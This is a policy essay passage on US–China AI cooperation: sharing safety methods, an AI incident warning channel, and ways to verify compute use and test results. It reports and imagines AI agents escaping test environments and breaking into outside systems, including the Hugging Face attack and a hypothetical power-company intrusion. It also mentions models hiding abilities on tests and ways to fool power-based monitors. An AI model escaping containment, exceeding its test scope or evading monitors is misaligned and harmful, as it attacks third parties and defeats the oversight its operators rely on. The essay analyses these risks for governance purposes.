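Advocates of sharing safety technology often cite the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, at the height of the Cold War, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

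By later accounts, China asked for help with similar locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. The wish to prevent an accident was presumably just as strong, but it was not enough because the safety device was hard to separate from the weapon.

Some AI safety work resembles the early locks. Standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft do not make the model more capable, and a company can adopt them without revealing its security arrangements. Report formats and test software are similar. The recipient of any of these can inspect it and then build its own version.

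The comparison fails for the rest of a capability test. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a developer can use a test to train a model to be better at the dangerous task. A lock also works only while the owner keeps the weapon. The Soviet Union kept its warheads, whereas the developer of an open-weight model in effect gives out copies. And a good lock lasts for years, while a test can become too easy within months, so testers would have to keep meeting and could reveal something by accident each time.

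### When a safety method also improves the model

Critics of safety cooperation object that many safety methods also make models better, so sharing them amounts to sharing capabilities. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from its original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

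If one country had kept training with human feedback secret, sharing it would have helped a rival substantially. The objection is therefore sound for new methods that change the model itself, but much weaker for methods that are already public. Companies in both countries have used human feedback for years, so American and Chinese researchers could discuss its known faults while revealing little that would help the other side. The risk of sharing depends on how much sooner the rival gets something than it would have by its own efforts.

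If a safety method also improves the product, developers will adopt it without being monitored because they have no incentive to leave it out. This would not reassure an American official whose main fear is losing the lead, but it means such methods tend to spread anyway.

Whether the objection applies to a test depends on what the score rewards. Training a model on a capability test makes it more dangerous, as in RAND's example of the hacking test. Training it to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, at least until someone removes the refusals. So tests of safeguards are safer to share than tests of capability. Safeguard tests also need some harmless questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks.

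Knight and Singer would exclude any method that requires access to a model's inner workings, which would avoid most of the risk of sharing capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander are less strict. Their list of subjects includes alignment (making models do what people intend) and containment (keeping a model inside a safe environment). Containment methods are fairly low-risk to share because they operate outside the model. Unpublished alignment methods are much closer to human feedback training, so American companies would have good reason to withhold them.

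### What the two governments might exchange

The official plan is still vague. In September 2026 the White House said the Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for tests, but he did not announce an agreement, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. "Practices" could mean anything from a glossary to a collection of prompts that defeat safeguards.

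MacCarthy and Schonander recommend exchange without bargaining, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls "parallel". This approach suits the first four layers well. If the United States shared a report format and China sent nothing useful in return, the United States would lose very little.

It would also gain little if the exchange stopped there. A shared format makes the results each side chooses to publish easier to compare, which helps only if both sides publish, and it does not reveal whether a particular Chinese model is dangerous. MacCarthy, writing alone, wants to go much further over time, with common standards and pre-release certification covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Companies would then lose a lot by failing a test, so they would have reason to hide weaknesses or train their models to pass, and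 each government would suspect the other of letting its companies do so.

Even a modest exchange needs the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatched delegations in Geneva for the discussion's drift towards politics and trade. The problem is partly organisational. Asia Society finds that neither government has an arrangement that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security. Testers may not know what they are allowed to disclose, while the officials who could tell them may not recognise a dangerous detail. Each government could settle this by deciding beforehand, layer by layer, what its delegates may discuss.

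A sensible first exercise would use an open-weight model that both sides already have, such as GLM-5.2. American and Chinese testers could separately give it the same harmless laboratory questions, fill in the same form and compare the results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or a hazardous question. If one team got a much higher score from the model, the other would learn that its own testing was too weak and could improve it without being told how.

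## Would a warning channel for AI incidents be used?

Comparing safety tests can take months, but an AI agent that escapes from a test can break into foreign computers within hours, and its victims may think another government sent it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This is currently the main confidence-building measure between them, a modest step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting either side's forces or technology. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based researcher interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), thinks such a channel is easily within reach but wonders whether the two governments would use it effectively. Past channels suggest that governments will explain events their rival can see for itself and say little about other events.

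### What the two governments have agreed

China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan for AI talks in May, but its spokesperson spoke of a dialogue and did not mention a warning channel, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed such a channel, a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

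The White House announced the channel on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China confirmed it the next day in a statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called light on details. The two governments promised a "bilateral communication channel" in nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes side by side. The channel is for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Bessent had limited the channel to national security, but neither text does. Neither text mentions notification, and a government can keep a channel open for years without reporting anything on it.

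In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent returned to the stronger idea, describing an agreement to create a direct line on which each government would warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He probably did not mean that the line was already working. A report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), described a risk-notification channel as something Bessent hoped to build. Shi and Liu (2026) report in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that he said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue itself.

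The American text promised another exchange "by" November and the Chinese text one "in" November. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that a separate session had taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials may count that as the promised exchange. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported two days before the meeting that no public statement specified who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Neither government seems to have answered those questions since.

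Political support for the channel is hard to judge. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that the American guardrail was the Department of Justice. He could still accept a channel the next day because it places no limits on any company. But an agreement that required so little of him is weak evidence that his officials will use the channel when a warning would embarrass them.

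### How earlier channels fared

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in full. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up the original hotline, a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed messages instead of speech, and each side wrote in its own language, so translators could be accurate and leaders had time to think. Operators tested it every hour, often with passages from literature.

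The US–Soviet hotline was first put to serious use in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the planes were in the air, since Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. He gave away no secret, because the Soviet forces could already see the planes.

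Leaders could still lie over the US–Soviet hotline. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said publicly that this was false.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, whose annual meetings continued after that invasion, dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the agreement, captains had to signal their intentions, stay out of the way of the other side's formations and stop practising attacks by aiming guns at its ships. Complaints went through naval attachés, who could settle them without publicity. Serious incidents became less common, but the rules helped little when the two governments disagreed about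 the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. In early 2023, a Chinese balloon that Washington said was used for spying crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately requested a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the proper atmosphere for one.

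China refused the call for reasons unrelated to the equipment. Its leaders had little to gain from talking, because the balloon was already in the sea, and refusing let them show their anger while losing almost nothing. Chinese officers may also be unable to speak until the party leadership has settled on a position. Some Chinese officials compare crisis lines to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They think American ships and aircraft would take more risks near China's coast if their commanders could rely on a phone call to get them out of trouble.

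Chinese officers have taken calls that were useful to them. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, learned that Chinese commanders feared an American attack. He reached General Li Zuocheng by phone to say that none was coming, and reached him again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

An escaped AI agent should be an easier subject than a patrol near China's coast, because neither government claims a right to release one into the other's hospitals. The seat-belt objection therefore has much less force. A channel can clear up an accident, but it can do little about an act that a government intends, such as state hacking. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled their nuclear notifications. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016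 to warn Moscow about interfering in the American election. Moscow received the message and continued to deny that it had interfered.

### What the channel would need

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Officials would have to settle at least six things in advance.

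Officials would start by defining an incident. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report disease outbreaks, are a useful model. A country must notify the World Health Organization if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, or it might lead to limits on travel or trade. For AI, officials could ask whether a system acted outside its operator's control, whether it could reach computers in the other country, whether it could do serious damage and whether the other side might mistake it for an attack. Reporting should require a yes to the first question and at least one of the others. The first requirement would exclude deliberate spying, which neither government is going to report.

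The definition also has to specify which government must report an incident. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, which works when a company runs the model itself. But if a criminal in a third country downloaded Kimi K3 and used it against an American hospital, Beijing might not know. Giving the duty to the country that hosts the computers running the agent would be more practical.

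Severity levels and deadlines belong together, since the worst incidents need the fastest warning. An invented scheme might look like this:

| Level | Example | First message within |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | An escaped agent is inside the other country's power network | 1 hour |
| Serious escape | An agent has left its test environment and may have copied itself abroad | 24 hours |
| Contained fault | Staff stopped an agent in time, but other developers may have the same fault | 30 days |

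A government can meet these deadlines only if companies tell it quickly. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical networks one hour to report a serious cyber incident. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers 15 days to report most safety incidents. An American official could therefore miss a one-hour deadline by two weeks without hiding anything, unless the hour began only when the government found out. Harjani calls private-sector involvement a missing element. The companies might cooperate. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for fast, shared incident reporting, and that OpenAI called that month for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels.

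Each side also needs named contacts who are on duty day and night, understand computer networks and can send a first message without waiting for a minister. Bessent and He negotiated the AI channel, but neither is the right person to answer it around the clock. The contacts must be able to pass warnings on to the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the case from which he could order a nuclear strike.

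Governments would find it easier to send warnings if rules set out what they could withhold. A first message could give the time of the escape, the addresses of the machines involved, whether the agent is still active and how to recognise it. The sender could withhold the model's parameters, its instructions and the company's name. Both governments could also promise not to use a warning sent promptly as grounds for sanctions. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Nobody could enforce the governments' promise, but a government that broke it would receive fewer warnings.

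Finally, the channel needs regular drills. Daily test messages would show whether anyone was staffing the channel, and twice a year one side could send a mock incident and time the other's reply. A government would then have some evidence, before a real emergency, of how its rival behaves. Drills might also expose unforeseen problems, like one that arose in July 2026, when a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's staff from using them for defence, and the staff turned to an open model from China. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described this to the Security Council, according to Roytburg.

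### An agent crosses the border

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several escapes in 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* also lists three organisations that Anthropic's models compromised in July, and later cases of Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acting outside the intended scope of their tests. One escape reached a foreign government's computers. OpenAI said that in June a model had entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It said it had no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

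Suppose the next victim is a Chinese power company. An American developer is testing how well a new agent can hack. The agent finds a connection that the staff forgot to close, leaves the test environment and breaks into the power company from machines in several countries. Three hours later, Chinese engineers notice hundreds of coordinated intrusions and trace some to American data centres. Two hours after that, the developer's staff realise what has happened and call the US government.

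If Washington keeps quiet, officials in Beijing have to guess whether the incident was an accident or an American military operation, because the two would look much alike from inside the network. Tsinghua CISS, the research centre where Sun works, has warned that deep mistrust makes it easy to misread such incidents as intentional escalation. Beijing might retaliate against an American power company, and Washington, knowing it had ordered no attack, might treat the retaliation as unprovoked.

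| | United States, sending the warning | China, receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | A lower risk of retaliation; help in finding copies of the agent | Evidence that this may be an accident; a faster way to find and remove the agent |
| Costs | An admission of fault; clues to what its newest model can do | A risk of trusting a false warning; a reply that reveals which systems the agent entered |

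The American decision depends heavily on the chance that China will trace the attack anyway. Call that chance q. Let w be what the United States loses by sending a warning, and c what it loses if it stays silent and China finds out. Leaving aside any wish to spare the Chinese company, a warning pays when:

q × c > w

Suppose w is 2 and c is 10. Washington should then warn if q is above 20%, and it probably would be, because hundreds of agents breaking into a power company leave plenty of traces. But if American officials expected Beijing to publicise the admission and Congress to punish them for it, w might be 6, and q would have to exceed 60%. The promise not to penalise prompt warnings is meant to bring w back down. The warning should also come before China accuses the United States, because after that it would sound like an excuse.

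China cannot take the warning at face value, because a government that was attacking on purpose could send the same one to make the other side relax. Chinese engineers should therefore keep their defences up and take only steps that would be sensible even if the warning were false, such as checking their logs for the traces it described. They should be wary of advice to shut down equipment. Washington could make its account more credible by announcing the exact minute the developer would switch off its machines. If the intrusions from those machines stopped on time, China would at least know that the sender could end them and had chosen to. The message would have to mention any copies of the AI running elsewhere, or continued attacks would make an honest warning look false.

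If a Chinese agent attacked an American company, Beijing would have more to lose by sending a warning. Washington has already threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions over distillation, and an admission about Kimi K3 would give supporters of sanctions another argument. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials defend safety talks partly because the talks offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible. Short messages with fixed contents would suit them better than an open-ended duty to explain.

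### A discovery nobody wants to share

Unlike most accidents, a discovery may leave no traces in the other country. On 5 December 2026 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

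Washington briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). No public account suggests that Washington told Beijing before the announcement.

A channel for incidents would not have obliged it to tell Beijing, because no AI system had escaped or attacked anyone. Even under a wider definition, silence would have had the lower expected cost. Chinese officials could hardly have detected work inside two American companies, so q was very low before the announcement. If q was 5% and c was still 10, the expected cost of silence was only 0.5. The cost of telling Beijing could be far higher. American intelligence agencies might be able to use the weaknesses to read Chinese messages, and Chinese mathematicians would need only the name of an affected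 algorithm to know where to look.

A country would have good reason to tell its rival, because American and Chinese banks rely on some of the same cryptography and a criminal who found the weaknesses could rob both. China also cannot protect itself just by following American advice, since its government uses Chinese algorithms for much of its own work and began seeking its own quantum-resistant standards in 2025. But the National Security Agency had similar reasons to report the Windows flaw behind WannaCry, and it kept the flaw secret for years. A Chinese company that made such a discovery would almost certainly tell its own government first, and Beijing would have the same motives to keep it secret.

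So no channel is likely to carry the methods, or the names of the algorithms while they remain secret. A channel could carry the public announcement a few hours early. Washington would lose almost nothing by this, and Chinese officials could ask questions before rumours spread. But they could put little trust in American assurances that China's military codes were safe, because Washington would have reason to give those assurances whether or not they were true.

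The two governments would do better to state openly that the channel excludes secret discoveries. If they promised to report every serious danger, the first concealed discovery to come to light would look like a breach, and might discredit the channel's use for accidents as well.

### Smaller steps

Publishing safety frameworks requires even less trust. China's government already publishes one, and so do leading American developers. A rival can learn from these documents which dangers developers test for and which results should stop a release. A government or company loses little by publishing even if nobody abroad does the same. But frameworks state what developers promise to do, and outsiders would learn more if developers also reported what they did the last time a model crossed a threshold.

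Notice of major tests would be more informative. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other before launching missiles beyond their own territory in the other's direction. In September 2024 China gave the United States some advance notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, although no treaty between them required it. A government could similarly give the dates of a large AI hacking test and the addresses of any test machines connected to the internet. If an attack came from one of those addresses, defenders would have reason to suspect an accident and would know whom to call. A hostile government could use the notice as cover for a deliberate attack, so defenders would still have to check. Notice of a new training run would be harder to obtain, because it would reveal how soon a stronger model might arrive.

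Along with the AI channel, ABC News reported that the two militaries plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. An escaped agent could easily reach a military network. The two governments should decide beforehand which line would carry the first warning, so that civilian staff and military officers do not each assume the other has sent it.

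## What could each side check without taking the other's word?

A government warned about an escaped AI agent may have only minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. Promises about training and testing AI models leave more time for verification, which means using evidence rather than assurances to check whether a party's statement or commitment is true. Good checks reduce the trust needed for cooperation, but the checks that provide the strongest proof often reveal the most to the inspector, which gives a rival a reason to refuse them.

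| Claim, from easiest to hardest | How to check it | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| A government or company has published a document | Read it and keep a dated copy | Nothing secret |
| A data centre exists | Satellite images, electricity records | Its location and rough size |
| It holds a certain number of chips | Visit and examine a random sample | Chip types, layout, perhaps suppliers |
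| A training run used a certain amount of compute | Power meters, network devices, re-running samples | Anything from the site's activity to the model itself |
| A test result is genuine | Sealed hardware or a cryptographic proof | The score |
| No hidden project exists | Chip tracking, informants, intelligence | Whatever turns up, but never certainty |

### Documents, buildings and chips

Anyone can read the new version of China's AI safety framework and confirm that it has been revised. The publisher could quietly change the text later, but a dated copy would expose that.

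Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to spot, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could pass for that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

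Each government can observe the other's territory by satellite without permission. Electricity records would help identify AI data centers, but the other country's utilities would have to supply the records, and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady power.

Inspectors have to visit a data centre to count its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how American officials or accredited auditors could check chips that the United States has approved for export. The data centre's owner sends its inventory in advance. Inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the inventory and export records, and take photographs stamped with the time and place.

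In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that inspections could begin as soon as governments let inspectors in. They would also install cameras to make sure that the chips stay where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describes inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

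Identifying chips by serial number would cause trouble between the United States and China, because the numbers could reveal which Chinese sites hold chips that arrived in breach of American export controls and help Washington find the smugglers. Inspectors could instead attach their own numbered, tamper-evident tags. These would prevent a host from presenting the same chip twice, but would not reveal where the host had bought it.

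Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in each answer would show the farthest it could be from that server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake its answers from somewhere else.

### Fingerprints and random checks

No company would let a foreign inspector read all its records. With a cryptographic commitment, a company can commit to the contents of its records now and disclose chosen parts later. The method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or make another file with the same fingerprint.

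Suppose a company has 1,000 racks (cabinets of chips) and has to account for what each did in March:

1. It writes a record for each rack and adds a long random number, so that outsiders cannot guess the contents and test their guesses against the fingerprint.
2. It publishes the 1,000 fingerprints and keeps the records.
3. Inspectors then choose 60 racks at random.
4. The company discloses the records and random numbers for those 60.
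5. The inspectors recalculate the fingerprints. If they match, the company has not altered the records since it published the fingerprints.
6. The inspectors compare the records with other evidence, such as the chips in the rack or readings from a power meter.

The company must publish the fingerprints before the inspectors choose which racks to check, or it could write honest records for those 60 racks alone. The last step is just as necessary, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the records haven't changed, and they could have been false from the start.

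Random checks work well against widespread cheating. If the company has misreported 5% of its racks, each check has a 95% chance of landing on an honest one. The chance that 60 checks find at least one false record is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The chance of detection depends heavily on the share of false records but hardly at all on the total number of racks, so 60 checks would do about as well at a site with 100,000 racks. If the company misreported only 1% of its racks, 60 checks would catch it 45% of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, inspectors need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of detecting them.

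The calculation doesn't cover undeclared sites, because the inspectors choose from the company's own list. Suppose all 1,000 entries are true, but the company runs another 1,000 racks in a warehouse it left off the list. Inspectors could examine every declared rack, find no false entries, and still not learn that the warehouse existed.

### How much compute did a training run use?

The number of chips and the time they ran set an upper limit on the compute a company could have used. Suppose a site ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors have confirmed how 6.8 million of those were used. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is typical of large training runs, the other 400,000 chip-hours could supply about 6 × 10^23 operations. The draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap a training run at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.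 The unexplained chip-hours would therefore be too few to exceed even the strictest cap, although a company could combine gaps from several months or sites.

The hard part is confirming what the chips were doing, and power readings are the least intrusive evidence of that. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated what a meter on a data centre's supply would record. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, five minutes of readings, taken twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

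Kimpson and his co-authors then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, a model trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to perform as well as one trained normally. These results still need testing at a real data centre, where other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

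Researchers have tested ways to identify a single chip's workload on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even on models new to their classifier. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current during permitted work and flagged readings that differed from it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

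A cheat could defeat this monitor by corrupting the recordings of permitted work used to set its alarm level. Kimpson used 340 five-second recordings. Adding 18 recordings of training made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure what the chips were doing when the recordings were made.

Power readings may show that a company trained something, but not which model or on what data. Inspectors can check the company's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. Xia, Xu and Wang of Shenzhen University built a system that does this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model (*ReplayAudit*, 2026). The company commits to a record of every training step and regularly saves the complete state of the run. After the company has sealed the records, the auditor chooses steps at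 random, loads the last state saved before each one, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

The prototype caught false reports and skipped steps during the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives slightly different numbers, which could hide cheating, but Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A small number of random checks can still miss falsified steps. If a company falsified 10 steps out of 200, ten random checks would have only a 41% chance of catching at least one. Concentrating checks on steps with unusual figures cut the auditing time by 49% and 67% in two tests, but raised it by 38% in a third, where the falsified steps looked ordinary.

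The auditor in this system sees the training data and the model's parameters, which neither an American nor a Chinese company would show a rival government. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but they say this would be difficult.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would reveal much less. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and make fingerprints of all the traffic. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, but they could later pick some and require the company to show, inside a secure facility, that the matching traffic came from declared work. The aim is to stop a company from getting the results of secret work out of the building. The main weakness is that a company could hide information in its model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case,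 a company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a site with 200,000 chips in under three days.

Inspectors could also restrict what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart favour fast connections within small groups of perhaps 128 chips and slow connections between the groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would examine the network equipment and would not need to see the company's code.

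### Is a test result genuine?

A company could test a harmless model and sell a different one, or invent the score. A secure enclave of the kind OpenMined has been developing can prevent both if the two sides trust the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which the enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping the questions secret from the developer, which would also make it harder to train a model to hide its abilities on that test.

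Each side would still have to trust the chip's maker. If the enclave ran on Nvidia hardware, Beijing would need to believe that no American agency could access it. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, avoids this problem. The developer commits to a model, the auditor chooses the test material, and the developer returns a score with a proof that the committed model produced it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), making a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking it took less than half a second.

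Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that proofs for the largest models cost orders of magnitude more than companies could afford in everyday use. A government might pay much more per proof for a few hundred test questions than a company would to serve millions of customers. But a proof would confirm a score even if weak elicitation had made it too low.

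### Is software easier to hide than missiles?

Sceptics of AI agreements point out that a trained model fits on a portable drive, while a missile needs a launcher. They are right about models that already exist, because no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy.

Training a new frontier model is harder to hide, because it takes thousands of chips, megawatts of power and a large staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It treats checking declared work and finding undeclared work as separate problems, and most of the methods above help only with the first.

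The public evidence on undeclared chips has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has located large sites that hold 15% of them. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributes about 1.1 million more to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

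A hidden site matters more if the agreement sets a strict compute cap. At the same 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to reach a cap of 10^25 operations and about eight years to reach one of 10^27. Loose caps are therefore easier to verify, but they permit more dangerous models. Hidden sites also become a bigger problem over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

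A small secret site could also assist a large declared one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how researchers could develop a forbidden training method on hidden chips and then apply it in a monitored data centre. Inspectors who reviewed the training there might recognise the method, but they could not detect it if the researchers also did the training in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre hidden on the seabed.

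Tracking new chips from the factory should work better than searching for old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. But China is building its own chip industry, and the US could not track chips made there unless China admitted inspectors to its factories.

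People may be the best source on hidden projects. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, none of which requires new technology. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. An engineer who exposed a secret Chinese programme would risk prison, so informants might be much scarcer in China than in the United States.

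### What is ready and what is not

| Study | Possible now | Still needs engineering | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Counting chips on site; cameras | Most other methods | Years for most; under two years to design and test one device that fits existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Secure chips, network devices, sensors | Little preparation for the first group, major research for the second |
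| Koopmanschap and Barten | Finding sites above about 10 megawatts | Finding smaller or deliberately hidden sites | Perhaps impossible for the smallest |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Buying most of the components | Building and attacking a complete device | A small team of engineers for a few months, for a demonstration |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Installing a slow power meter | Trials at real data centres | A modest meter for the inspector; roughly two to four times the compute for a cheat |
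| Xia and colleagues | Re-running parts of small fine-tuning jobs | Hiding the model from the auditor | Depends on how many steps the auditor repeats |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Proving scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters | Proofs for frontier models | About two minutes per proof at that size |

Most of these estimates come from people who design the methods, who tend to be optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct for this with pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare article that builds on this work concludes that verification is possible but "not trivial".

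The engineering also remains undone. Scher and Thiergart made their estimate of under two years in November 2024. When Cankaya and colleagues published their own device design in June 2026, they were still encouraging others to build a first demonstration. The companies and governments that could pay for this work have had little reason to hurry, since no agreement requires it yet.

### Is inspection just espionage?

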